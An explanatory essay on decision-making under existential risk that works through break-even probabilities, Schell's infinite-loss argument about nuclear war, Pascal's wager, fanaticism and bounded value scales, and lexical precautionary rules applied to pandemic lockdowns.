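# Does it matter how bad an irreversible catastrophe would be? Unknown and unlimited losses in decisions about existential risk

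## The question and the arithmetic of an irreversible loss

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had, by extinction or in some other way. The usual candidates are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. People can rebuild after an ordinary disaster, however terrible, and take more care the next time, but they cannot do so after an existential catastrophe. Any decision about how much risk to accept therefore has to rest on estimates made before the event. The size of the loss is one of the hardest things to estimate.

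In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) compared human history to a journey through a wilderness. In the mid-twentieth century, when nuclear weapons arrived, the travellers came through a high pass and found that the only way forward was "a crumbling ledge on the brink of a precipice". Ord wrote that if they fall, they lose everything, and that they do not know how likely they are to fall.

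The size of the loss from an existential catastrophe may affect how much time and comfort humanity should give up to reduce the risk. A hiker has little reason to care whether a cliff is two hundred metres high or two thousand, since either fall is fatal. The loss of humanity's future is less clear-cut. The catastrophe could be a known endpoint, whose loss is finite and known, or it could bring an unbounded loss, to which nobody can set an upper limit.

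People making decisions about existential risk may not know how bad a catastrophe would be, how likely it is, or whether anyone could recover from it. Ord guessed that the risk of existential catastrophe this century is about one in six, and warned that no such figure can be precise. People may also not know the threshold past which a catastrophe happens and nobody can undo it. Suppose they are walking through fog towards a cliff, and its edge is equally likely to be at any of the next hundred paces. The first pace carries a 1% chance of a fall. After fifty safe paces, the next carries a 2% chance, even though the edge has not moved.

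People can face one, both or neither of these unknowns. H. Orri Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* gives the example of Russian roulette, in which the player knows both the chance (one in six) and the outcome (death). A smoker knows that the danger is lung cancer but not their own chance of getting it. With geo-engineering or a radically new technology, people may know neither the chance nor the harm.

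### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives several reasons not to define existential catastrophe simply as human extinction. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will one day be unable to support life, so the catastrophe would be dying out early. The end of *Homo sapiens* need not matter if successors with the same intelligence and capacity for feeling take its place. And some outcomes seem about as bad as extinction even though they leave people alive. Survivors of a nuclear war might live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation. A totalitarian regime might keep the whole world in misery forever. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support.

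Greaves therefore uses early extinction as a benchmark and calls a catastrophe existential if it would be about as bad or worse. This benchmark works only for people who think early extinction would be enormously bad, which some ethical views deny. It also doesn't specify how to measure badness.

One way to define an existential catastrophe is in hindsight, as an event that does in fact cause the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. On this definition, nobody can be certain at the time whether an event is an existential catastrophe. A world dictatorship that looked permanent but fell after forty years would not have been one. The definition also includes some odd cases. Helping a stranger across the road slightly changes who meets whom and which children are born, and if the consequences eventually include a permanent tyranny, then the help was an existential catastrophe.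 Greaves finds this arguably a little strange but perhaps correct, and harmless in practice, since refusing to help might equally have led to disaster.

The alternative is a forward-looking definition based on expected value, the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. An existential catastrophe is then an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Greaves applies both definitions to a global dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow. It has a 99% chance of turning out to be an existential catastrophe on the backward-looking definition, but it is already one from the first day on the expected-value definition, because nearly all the expected value has been lost. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) had proposed the expected-value definition in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* because of cases like this, in which a loss is neither quite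 permanent nor quite reversible. If the hope of escape later disappears, they count that as another existential catastrophe, since most of the remaining expected value is lost too.

Greaves prefers the forward-looking version, with the added condition that the loss be permanent. Immediate, painless extinction is the benchmark for losing the whole, and a "large fraction" could reasonably mean 50% or 90%. Because the loss is defined as a fraction, showing that an event would destroy 90% of the value of the future does not show how much value that is. The future might hold a few more centuries of human life or hundreds of millions of years of it. People can therefore agree that an event would be an existential catastrophe and still have very little idea of the size of the loss.

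### The break-even probability

The simplest version of the decision has two options. A society can take a risky step or refuse it. Refusing leaves things as they are, for a score of 0. If the step goes well, it brings a benefit B. With probability p it crosses the threshold instead and brings a loss L. The expected value of the step is

(1 − p) × B − p × L

and the step is better than refusing when this is above 0, which happens when

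p < B / (B + L).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, the chance of catastrophe at which taking the step and refusing it are equally good. L appears there with B because in a catastrophe the society suffers the damage and also loses the benefit it hoped for.

With B set at 1, the break-even probability is 10% for a loss L of 9, 1% for a loss of 99 and 0.1% for a loss of 999. Once L is much larger than B, making the loss ten times worse makes the break-even probability about ten times smaller. This probability depends only on the ratio of L to B.

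Researchers who study medical decisions know the same formula well, although it is not widely used in clinics. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes the original version, by Pauker and Kassirer, which gives the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat a patient without further tests. This threshold is the harm of treating a healthy person divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of treating a sick one. Treatment corresponds to refusing the risky step, which does some harm if there was no danger and a great deal of good if there was. Doctors can take the benefits and harms from trials on earlier patients, but human extinction has no earlier cases to draw on.

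Suppose the society does not know L, but thinks 9 and 99 equally likely. The expected loss, the average of the possible losses weighted by probability, is 54. The break-even probability is 1/55, or about 1.8%, the same as for a loss known to be 54, because only the average loss matters here. Averaging the two break-even probabilities, 10% and 1%, would be a bad mistake. The society would then accept any chance up to 5.5%, but at 5.5% the step has an expected value of about −2, a loss twice the size of the intended benefit.

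The figure of 54 is right only if the chance of falling is the same whatever the depth. Djulbegovic and colleagues stress the matching condition in medicine, that the probabilities and the values of the outcomes be independent. Suppose a shallow drop of 9 goes with a solid ledge and no chance of a fall, while a deep drop of 99 goes with a 2% chance. The average chance of a fall is 1% and the average depth is 54. The step only just breaks even, because any fall will be a fall of 99, but using the average depth makes it look comfortably safe. The formula should instead use the average loss given that a fall occurs.

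Some physicists have had to name an acceptable chance of ending the world. Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, recounts the worry at Los Alamos in the 1940s that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In an interview published in 1959, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly recalled deciding not to proceed if the chance of global catastrophe proved greater than three in a million. Treated as a break-even probability, that threshold implies a loss about 333,000 times as large as the benefit of the bomb. The figure suggests what Compton thought worth risking, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the danger. Kent could find no calculation that would produce it, and Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the project, suggested that Compton had made it up and that it was far too large.

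Kent's main subject was the remote possibility that collisions in a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States would create a kind of matter that consumed the Earth. One group of physicists used the observed rate of supernovae to argue that the chance of this happening over the collider's ten years was below two in a hundred million, and called this bound safe. Kent multiplied the bound by the six billion people then alive and got an expected loss of up to 120 deaths, though the true risk may well have been zero. Kent argued that the bound was not reassuring by itself, because no government would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The leader of a CERN panel on the question called the multiplication "absurd". But without multiplying by the number of deaths, a small chance of a laboratory accident would look the same as an equally small chance of the end of the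 world.

Kent used British policy on radioactive waste to estimate what chance of a catastrophe at the collider would be acceptable. The policy did not accept a chance above one in a million per year of an event that would kill about five people. Kent scaled that up to the death of everyone alive and got a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Including the people who might otherwise live over the next billion years lowered the limit to about 10⁻²². The limit fell by a factor of ten million only because Kent had counted a larger loss.

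Some people will object that a catastrophe on this scale should not go into the same sum as ordinary gains. Stefánsson points out that the sum treats catastrophes like any other loss, so there is always some chance of human extinction small enough to be worth accepting for a 0.1% rise in the world's output. In reply to those who find this hard to accept, Stefánsson notes that people cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, at some small risk to their lives. The comparison is limited, since a pedestrian who dies leaves everyone else's future intact. But that difference is a reason to put a much larger L into the formula, and perhaps not a reason to abandon it.

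### When the size of the loss drops out

Sometimes the society can decide without knowing L. Suppose that B is 1 and everyone agrees that L is between 9 and 999. A step with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe is then a bad bet for every L in that range, and more research into L would waste money as far as this decision is concerned. A step with less than a 0.1% chance is worth taking for every L in the range. If the chance is between 0.1% and 10%, the answer depends on L.

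The size of the loss also doesn't affect the choice when the options differ only in p. If two ledges lead to the same valley above the same drop, the firmer one is better, however deep the drop is. Something close to this holds when people compare existential risks. Ord, in *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, a talk from 2019, observed that "the stakes are similar, but some risks are much more likely than others". Much of the ranking then depends on probability, although Ord also wanted to know how tractable and how neglected each risk is.

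The size of the loss matters once taking the safer route means giving something up. If B is the benefit of the journey and L is the loss from a fall, lowering the chance of a fall from 2% to 1% is worth (B + L) × 1%. With B at 1, that is 0.1 if L is 9, and 1 if L is 99, which equals the whole benefit of the journey. So a society can know which option is safer and still need L to work out how much money, time and other benefits it should be willing to give up for precaution. By the same arithmetic, a cut from 51% to 50% is worth just as much, but Stefánsson doubts whether this is right when the last percentage point removes the danger altogether.

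The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a rule of thumb, Maxipok, for people who want to do good impartially: maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) sets out when this would be sound. Futures would have to be either very good or nearly worthless, with hardly anything in between, and no action could change that. The options would then differ almost only in how likely they make existential catastrophe. The paper's counterexample is a world government that cuts the risk of extinction by bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0 but makes civilisation 5% less valuable ever after. Maxipok favours the government. But if V is the value of the future without the government, provided civilisation survives, the expected value is 0.95V with the government and 0.99V without it. The government is worse for any positive V, because the value it removes and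 the value it protects are both fractions of V.

### What the formula takes for granted

The break-even formula works only if the loss is finite. If extinction were an infinite loss, as some opponents of nuclear weapons have held, the break-even probability would be zero and no finite benefit would justify any risk of it. The formula also requires a known distribution of possible losses, from which to calculate an average. For climate change, some economists doubt that a finite average exists, because the probability of a loss may fall too slowly as its size increases.

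The arithmetic assumes a single decision-maker who both pays for the precaution and gains from it. When countries face a common threshold, however, each can hope that the others will pay. The arithmetic also leaves out learning. A society that can study a risk before deciding whether to take it has an option besides taking it or refusing it. Because the catastrophe is irreversible and a delay often is not, that option can be worth paying for.

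Lastly, the calculation needs a worst outcome, which is usually taken to be extinction, the loss of all the value the future would have had. But a future full of lasting suffering could be worse than no future, and the loss L would then be larger than the loss from extinction.

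## Nuclear war: Schell's argument that extinction is an infinite loss

By 1982 the world had some fifty thousand nuclear warheads, most of them American or Soviet. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), the American journalist Jonathan Schell argued that if a nuclear war might end the human species, that possibility alone settled what to do about the weapons. The book began as a series of essays in *The New Yorker*, became a bestseller and helped revive the movement for nuclear disarmament.

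Schell claimed only that a full-scale nuclear war could cause human extinction, and accepted that this might be unlikely. But Schell wrote that every earlier risk had lain within "the frame of life". When a country loses a war or a city burns, people remain who can mourn, rebuild or turn to something else. Extinction would destroy the frame itself, and every human purpose with it. Schell concluded that nobody should treat the risk of extinction like an ordinary risk.

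Schell then offered a mathematical analogy. The chance of extinction may be a small fraction, but the stake is "humanly speaking, infinite, and a fraction of infinity is still infinity", so a low probability is no comfort. He argued that nobody has a right to gamble, because nobody would get another chance after losing. Governments must therefore act as though they knew for certain that using nuclear weapons would end the species.

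Schell supported the claim about the frame with a thought experiment comparing two catastrophes. In the first, a nuclear war kills billions of people, but a few million survive on a habitable Earth and may one day repopulate it. In the second, a substance sterilises everyone without shortening any lives, and the species dies out. In *The Fate of the Earth*, Schell calls this loss of all future generations a "second death", separate from the deaths of the people now alive.

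The example is a good reason to think that counting the dead leaves out part of the loss, but it doesn't show that this further loss is infinite. If humanity would have died out eventually, the number of generations lost is finite, however large.

### What people knew in 1982

Schell relied heavily on a 1975 report by the US National Academy of Sciences on the worldwide effects of a 10,000-megaton war. The academy expected damage to the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light, and a temporary cooling of about one degree Fahrenheit. Smoke and dust might have added another degree. Cooling on that scale could have ended wheat farming in Canada. Fallout would have raised the cancer death rate by about 2%. The academy also warned that no adequate climate models existed and that it could not rule out "dramatic" changes.

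None of these effects would kill everyone by itself. Schell argued that extinction was possible because the effects would combine and interact in ways nobody could predict, and because scientists had probably not yet found them all.

Brian Martin, an Australian researcher and peace activist, read the same studies and found no evidence that extinction was more than a remote possibility. In *The fate of extinction arguments*, Martin (1983) pointed out that the estimates of ozone loss assumed very large warheads, whose fireballs rise into the stratosphere, whereas both superpowers had been switching to larger numbers of smaller warheads. Schell had also considered an attack of 10,000 megatons on the United States alone, although the whole Soviet arsenal came to perhaps 7,500. In Martin's worst case, the direct effects would kill about 500 million people and famine or economic collapse might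 kill several hundred million more, leaving about 4 billion survivors. Martin complained that Schell kept choosing the worst interpretation of the evidence, introducing it as a possibility and later treating it as a certainty.

Schell was right, though, that scientists had not found all the effects. Martin acknowledged the discovery in mid-1982 that smoke from burning cities and forests might block most sunlight for months and destroy a season's crops. In 1983 Carl Sagan and four colleagues used computer models of this "nuclear winter" to argue that human extinction could not be ruled out. *Nuclear weapons, extinction, and the Anthropocene* (van Munster and Sylvest, 2021) reports that critics of the models generally accepted that mass starvation would follow but thought humanity would survive.

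Martin's criticism concerns how likely extinction is, but the exact likelihood mattered less to Schell than the possibility. If the loss would be infinite, lowering the estimate from one in ten to one in a million does not change the conclusion. To refute Schell this way, Martin would have had to prove extinction impossible, which nobody can do for an event that has never happened. Almost no evidence can count against an argument that gives the same answer for every probability above zero, which is a reason to check its arithmetic carefully.

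### Why an infinite loss cannot favour the safer policy

Suppose that keeping nuclear weapons brings a 10% chance of extinction and disarmament brings a 0.1% chance. The figures are invented. If extinction is a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 100 with the weapons and 1 without them, so disarmament is far better. If extinction is an infinite loss, the two sums are

10% × ∞ = ∞ and 0.1% × ∞ = ∞.

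Schell treated extinction as an infinite loss to make the case for disarmament overwhelming. But if disarmament still leaves some chance of extinction, the expected loss is infinite with or without it. Subtracting one infinite loss from the other gives no answer, so the comparison provides no reason to prefer disarmament.

The argument would still work if disarmament reduced the chance of extinction to exactly zero, but Schell explained why disarmament could not do this. If governments destroyed every warhead, nations at war might rebuild their arsenals within months. Even if governments also destroyed the factories, people would still know the physics and could rebuild everything within a few decades at most. Disarmament could also fail in other ways, for example if one country cheated and attacked. Any realistic policy therefore leaves some chance of extinction, which on Schell's arithmetic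 means an infinite expected loss.

The political scientist Joseph Nye objected to the last step of the argument, calling the move from possibility to certainty "a verbal sleight-of-hand". Schell, however, asks governments to assume only that extinction would certainly follow *if* they used the weapons, so they can still try to make a war less likely. But this assumption can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose one policy carries a 10% chance of war, and one such war in a hundred would cause extinction, while another carries a 5% chance of war, and one in five would. The chance of extinction is 0.1% under the first policy and 1% under the second. A government that equates nuclear war with extinction will compare only the chances of war, choose the second policy, and make extinction ten times as likely. It will also repeat a mistake Schell had criticised in political leaders, who confused the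 destruction of the warring countries with the end of civilisation or of the species.

### Pascal's wager

The same difficulty appears in a much older argument. In the seventeenth century Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to try to believe in God, however doubtful God's existence, because the reward for believers is infinite. If p is the probability that God exists and f is the finite value of a believer's life if God does not, then the expected value of trying to believe is

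p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f = ∞.

A life without God has only a finite expected value, so any p above zero appears to be enough.

In *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, the philosopher Alan Hájek (2003) showed that Pascal's conclusion does not follow even if his premises are true. Hájek imagined someone who tosses a coin and tries to believe in God only if it lands heads. Half of an infinite expected value is still infinite, so this is as good as trying to believe outright. The same is true of letting a lottery ticket decide, or of going for a beer, since a person who does that still has some chance of ending up a believer. Every action therefore has infinite expected value, and "all practical reasoning turns out to be useless". Schell's argument has the same fault, because every policy has some chance of ending in extinction and therefore has an infinite expected loss.

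One way to repair the arithmetic is to add a rule that, among options of infinite value, people should choose whichever makes the prize most likely. For nuclear policy, this becomes a lexical rule to minimise the chance of extinction and consider other losses only to break ties. Hájek also considered the surreal numbers, a system in which infinite numbers come in different sizes and obey the usual laws of arithmetic. If extinction is a loss of ω, an infinite surreal number, then a 10% chance of it is a loss of 0.1ω and a 0.1% chance is a loss of 0.001ω. The expected loss is then a hundred times smaller with disarmament, as it should be.

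Both repairs let the argument rank the policies, but neither allows any trade-off between extinction and anything else. In surreal numbers, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a trillion is still worth an infinite amount, so it outweighs every finite loss. A government would have to accept a war certain to kill half of humanity if that made extinction less likely by one part in a trillion.

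A further objection, which goes back to Diderot, is that Pascal considered only one God, but there might be others, including some who punish Pascal's believers for ever. The objection also works with any other source of infinite reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* include the example of a pleasure machine that rewards people whatever they believe.

Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, applied these objections to climate change. Burning as much fossil fuel as possible might ruin the planet, but it might also provoke a political reaction that brought a Green government to power. Cutting emissions might prevent a catastrophe, or it might cause a depression, the rise of militarist regimes and a nuclear war. If the gains and losses are infinite, both policies have infinite expected benefits and infinite expected harms, so we cannot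 choose between them by calculating expected value. The same problem arises for disarmament and deterrence, the policy of preventing attack by threatening retaliation, because either could conceivably lead to extinction or to safety.

Rendall answers that the loss from extinction would be enormous but finite. If so, it matters that some of these stories are much more likely than others, and far-fetched dangers on one side no longer cancel well-supported dangers on the other. A small chance of a permanent catastrophe can still justify a great deal of precaution.

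### Finite losses with no upper limit

Treating extinction as a finite loss still leaves a difficulty. James Scouras, a specialist in nuclear risk, calls the consequences of existential risks "truly incalculable" in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (2019). An incalculable loss can be finite, but if nobody can set an upper limit to it, very small probabilities can again determine the decision.

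Suppose a government can remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction, but only by a measure that is certain to kill a million people. If extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁹ lives, counting all the people who would otherwise have lived, then the expected loss from leaving the risk alone is 10¹⁹ divided by 10¹², or ten million lives. A government that minimises the expected loss of life would therefore kill the million people. If the chance were a thousand times smaller, a future with a thousand times more people would give the same result. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the view that a tiny chance of a large enough gain or loss outweighs any certain gain or loss.

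Most people would refuse to kill the million, but it is hard to find a principle that allows them to refuse. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed this in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023) with a story about a bargain with the devil. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. The next ticket gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², or about 0.998. Each exchange multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of winning by only 0.1%, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket offers 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance of winning is less than one in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

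Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory for ranking gambles must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. On a reckless theory, one should make the whole series of trades, so a minute chance of a vast prize is better than any certain good. Recklessness is nearly the same as fanaticism. On a timid theory, one should stop at some point and turn down a slightly less likely prize, *however much* larger it is. On a non-transitive theory, each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first. This violates transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Someone who gives up transitivity may find, when choosing among all the tickets at once, that for every ticket there is a better one.

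The same trilemma applies to losses. A reckless government accepts a guaranteed disaster to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently worse one. A timid government will at some point accept any increase in the possible loss, however large, in exchange for a tiny reduction in its probability.

### The price of a bounded scale

The usual way to be timid is to put a limit on how bad any outcome can be. Suppose the badness of losing N lives is

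N / (N + 10 billion).

Losing ten billion lives scores 0.5, and every loss scores below 1. The certain deaths of a million people score about 0.0001. A one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction scores at most 0.000000000001, however large the future. So the government should save the million people rather than reduce the tiny risk, which is what most people wanted.

The problem arises at larger probabilities. A 50% chance of losing ten trillion lives scores 0.4995, while a 49.9% chance of losing 10¹⁹ lives scores 0.4990, which is slightly better. By this scoring, the government should accept a loss a million times larger to lower the probability of loss by a tenth of a percentage point. Beckstead and Thomas find this extreme willingness to risk very bad outcomes especially implausible. It is also hard to say why the later losses should count for so little, since a year of suffering does not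 seem to become less bad because many others have already happened.

Raising the ten billion in the formula to 10²⁵ solves this problem but brings back fanaticism. A loss of 10¹⁹ lives is then no longer close to the limit, so the government treats the two large losses sensibly. But for a future of 10¹⁹ lives, the one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction becomes about ten times as bad as the million certain deaths.

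A bounded scale also makes decisions depend on things that nobody can affect. Beckstead and Thomas ask whether helping hundreds of millions of very poor people could be trivial because a great deal of good had happened in remote galaxies long ago. It would be trivial if the total good in the universe were already close to the scale's upper limit. Similarly, human extinction might hardly matter if enough distant civilisations had already perished.

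Another proposal is to ignore any chance below some cut-off, such as one in a million. But a person can face the same small risk repeatedly. A danger with a yearly chance of one in two million would be ignored every year, yet over a million years it would have about a 39% chance of happening. Beckstead and Thomas add that the cut-off makes small differences in probability absurdly important near it. Saving one life with a probability slightly above the cut-off would be at least as good as saving any number of lives with a probability slightly below it.

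Recklessness is still uncomfortable, because someone who prefers a certain finite loss to a tiny chance of a large enough finite loss must, on very weak assumptions, also prefer it to a tiny chance of an infinite one. Beckstead and Thomas call this infinity obsession, and they think present knowledge of cosmology leaves infinite outcomes possible. So someone who denies that extinction is an infinite loss, as Schell claims, but sets no limit on how bad a finite loss can be, may still have to deal with infinite stakes. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that the practical harm could be limited, since protecting humanity's long-term survival may be the best policy whether or not infinite values count.

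The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues instead in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) that formal decision theory is a tool that fails when the values are huge, and that people can stop using it without being irrational. That seems a reasonable response to the devil's 50,000th ticket, but it gives less help to a government trying to choose the better of two nuclear policies.

The choice may not depend on the trilemma. If the chance of extinction from nuclear war is one in a thousand, then even on the bounded scale with ten billion in the formula, that risk is about as bad as the certain deaths of ten million people. Both a timid government and a reckless one would have strong reasons to reduce it.

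### The right to gamble

Philosophers writing soon after Schell compared nuclear policies using only finite quantities. Douglas Lackey argued in 1982 that a nuclear war between two armed superpowers would kill at least fifteen times as many people as a one-sided attack on a disarmed United States. Lackey (1985), in *Immoral Risks*, recalls that comparison before turning to moral objections of another kind. If the ratio is right, disarmament has the lower expected death toll unless it makes an attack more than fifteen times as likely as war is under deterrence.

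McMahan (1986) used a principle that gives extra attention to the worst outcome. Under this principle, a policy that makes a very bad outcome less likely is better even if it makes a much less bad outcome more likely, provided that the increase is not significantly larger than the decrease and the policy's other bad effects do not outweigh the benefit. McMahan concluded that the United States should give up nuclear weapons and rely on conventional defence. People who thought that deterrence prevented wars could reject this conclusion, but they would have to argue about probabilities, which Schell's arithmetic made unnecessary.

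Schell's claim that nobody has the right to gamble with extinction does not depend on an infinite loss either. It can rest on who takes the risk and who bears the loss. Rendall (2007), in *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation*, argued that if deterrence works as its supporters say, it lowers the risk of war for people alive today, but a catastrophic war is still almost certain eventually. The present generation benefits, while those who live after the war have to cope with devastation they never agreed to risk. Similarly, a trustee who bets a child's whole inheritance does wrong even if the expected return is good and the inheritance is finite.

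A right of this kind cannot forbid every chance of extinction, because disarmament carries one too. It is more plausible as a right against people who increase the danger, or leave it high, for their own benefit. In the 2017 paper Rendall defended something similar, a rule from the philosopher Hans Jonas that well-grounded fears of catastrophe should take priority over equally well-grounded hopes. Rendall argues that because the losses are huge and the predictions poor, governments will probably do better by ruling out such gambles than by calculating the expected value of each one. The rule must cover only a few dangers with a known cause and good evidence, such as nuclear war and climate change. Otherwise it would apply to television broadcasts, which might conceivably attract hostile aliens. Governments still have to judge which policy is more dangerous, and supporters of nuclear deterrence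 and disarmament disagree about this.

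## Pandemic lockdowns: a rule that treats every catastrophe as equally bad

A government can put safety first without following Schell in calling a catastrophe infinitely bad. Under a lexical rule, it makes a catastrophe as unlikely as possible and considers other costs and benefits only to break ties. Some philosophers have proposed this rule as an exact version of the precautionary principle, and have discussed it using the example of whether to lock down a country early in the Covid-19 pandemic.

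The precautionary principle is roughly the idea that people should act against a serious danger before scientists have proved that it exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. By the time researchers had established its link with lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. The best-known wording, in the United Nations' Rio Declaration of 1992, is that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. In 1998 a conference of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists at Wingspread went further and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity.

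Neither wording helps much when every option is dangerous. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* describes legal scholar Cass Sunstein's objection to a strong version of the principle, which forbids any threat to health, safety or the environment regardless of cost or likelihood. Failing to cut greenhouse gas emissions will probably cause many deaths, but cutting them might make many people worse off, so the principle forbids both. In a pandemic, it would forbid both locking down and staying open.

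The maximin rule chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The encyclopedia gives an example in which one option yields 7 in one set of circumstances and 6 in another, while a second option yields 15 and 5 respectively. Maximin favours the first option even if the first set of circumstances is 99% likely. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limited maximin to realistic threats where nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, the rejected options could end unacceptably, and people care little about gains beyond the guaranteed minimum. Maximin ignores how likely the worst outcome is, whereas the lexical rule considers how likely a catastrophe is and ignores how bad it would be.

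### Two scales

Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches proposed the lexical version in 2021. Daniel Steel and Bartha extended it in *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (2023) to answer the complaint that the principle gives no way to divide resources among several possible catastrophes, or between catastrophes and ordinary problems. Stefánsson sets out the simplest form of the rule and then criticises it in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* (2024).

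The rule scores each outcome on two separate scales. The first, u1, is −1 if the outcome is a catastrophe and 0 if it is not. The second, u2, measures ordinary costs and benefits. The expected value of u1 is therefore

−1 × (probability of catastrophe).

A government following the rule chooses the option with the highest expected u1, and looks at u2 only if two options tie.

Suppose a lockdown would cost the economy $500 billion and leave a 1% chance of catastrophe, while staying open would cost nothing and leave a 1.1% chance. The expected u1 is −0.010 with the lockdown and −0.011 without it, so the government locks down. It would do the same if the lockdown cost a hundred times as much. What the philosopher Christian Munthe calls the price of precaution matters only when the chances of catastrophe are exactly equal.

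The size of the loss has no effect either, because a catastrophe scores −1 on this scale whether it kills twenty thousand people or two billion. But the scores are finite, so a government can still prefer a 0.1% chance of extinction to a 10% chance, which it could not do under Schell's arithmetic.

But these scores treat every catastrophe as equally bad. If one policy has a 2% chance of overwhelming the hospitals and another has a 1% chance of ending the human species, a government that counts both outcomes as catastrophes must choose the second. It could add a third scale for extinction and consult that one first. That would correct this mistake, but only by taking some account of the size of the loss. A government that counts nothing as a catastrophe always has a u1 of 0, so it simply maximises expected u2. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023) have a more general lexical model that also includes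 ordinary expected utility as a special case.

Several catastrophes can also happen together. Steel and Bartha's model counts them as equally bad and minimises the expected number. Suppose one policy has a 10% chance of causing three catastrophes at once, and another has a 20% chance of causing one. The expected numbers are 0.3 and 0.2, so the second policy is better. Steel and Bartha call catastrophes terminal if "once one occurs, it makes no difference what happens afterward". Human extinction is the most plausible example. If the catastrophes in this case are terminal, two more add nothing to the first, so the government should choose the policy with the 10% chance.

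### Where catastrophe begins

The rule needs a line between catastrophes and other outcomes, but Bartha and DesRoches do not say where to draw it. *Unifying ‘the’ Precautionary Principle* summarises an earlier account of the principle, in which Steel proposed choosing a safety target and defining the harm as a failure to meet it. On that approach, where the line falls is partly a policy decision.

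Stefánsson's survey of catastrophic risk compares three definitions of catastrophe, using the example of a train accident at Kaprun in Austria that killed 155 people and led to two days of national mourning. In 2010, 552 people died on Austria's roads, but few people would call that a catastrophe.

Martin Peterson, a philosopher who works on risk, defines a catastrophe as any outcome whose value falls below some threshold. But it is difficult to decide what counts as one outcome. If a higher speed limit led to 155 extra deaths over four months, the government might count them as a single catastrophe or as many small accidents. Under a lexical rule, this choice could determine whether any economic benefit can justify the higher limit.

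Ralph Keeney defines one risk as more catastrophic than another if both have the same expected number of deaths but the first would kill more people at once. By this definition, a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is more catastrophic than one certain death. This ranks risks but doesn't separate catastrophes from other outcomes. The legal scholar Richard Posner does separate them, by defining a catastrophe as a harm "so great and sudden as to seem discontinuous" with what came before. Posner's definition suits the lexical rule best because the rule needs a sharp break, but in a pandemic the number of patients rises one at a time.

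### The expert who arrives late

In Stefánsson's main example, a government sets the line for a catastrophe at 10,000 extra patients needing intensive care (the number is invented). Its economists agree on how much the country would gain by staying open, and its health experts agree that staying open would lead to at most 9,999 such patients. The government is about to decide that the gain is worth it when another health expert, known for being controversial and the least trustworthy of them all, predicts 10,000. Everyone admits that there is some chance, however small, that this prediction is right. Under the lexical rule, the government must now lock down, however large the economic gain from staying open.

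Stefánsson finds this implausible, because from society's point of view the difference between 9,999 patients and 10,000 is trivial. Even if the hospitals had exactly 9,999 beds, only one person would go without, so each patient's average chance of missing out would be one in 10,000. That is sad, but it hardly explains why the government may risk having 9,999 patients for money but may never risk having 10,000.

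Steel and Bartha suggest that each patient's death might count as a catastrophe. Stefánsson replies that this may be true for the patient's family, or for the staff of a small intensive care unit, but not for a government setting national policy. Counting each death as a catastrophe would also forbid much of ordinary life. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, points out that many of us would drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend's headache, even though the trip might end in a fatal accident.

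The obvious remedy is to make the line vague, so that one more patient never turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe, but then the government's choices go in a circle. Suppose that 5,000 patients is clearly not a catastrophe and 15,000 clearly is. If one more patient never makes the difference, some economic gain is large enough to make a policy that leads to 5,001 patients better than one that leads to 5,000. The same holds for 5,002 and 5,001, and so on. After ten thousand such steps, each of which seemed an improvement, the government has reached a policy with 15,000 patients. But under the lexical rule the first policy is better than the last, whatever the economic gain. The sequence resembles the devil's tickets that Beckstead and Thomas described, with patients in place of lost chances of survival.

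The government might instead say that somewhere along the series it becomes indeterminate which of two neighbouring policies is better. If it may then choose either, its choices can still go in a circle. If it may choose neither, it has no permissible option when those two are the only ones available. The lexical rule therefore leads to one of the three results in Stefánsson's trilemma: a trivial difference has extreme consequences, choices go in circles, or no option is permissible.

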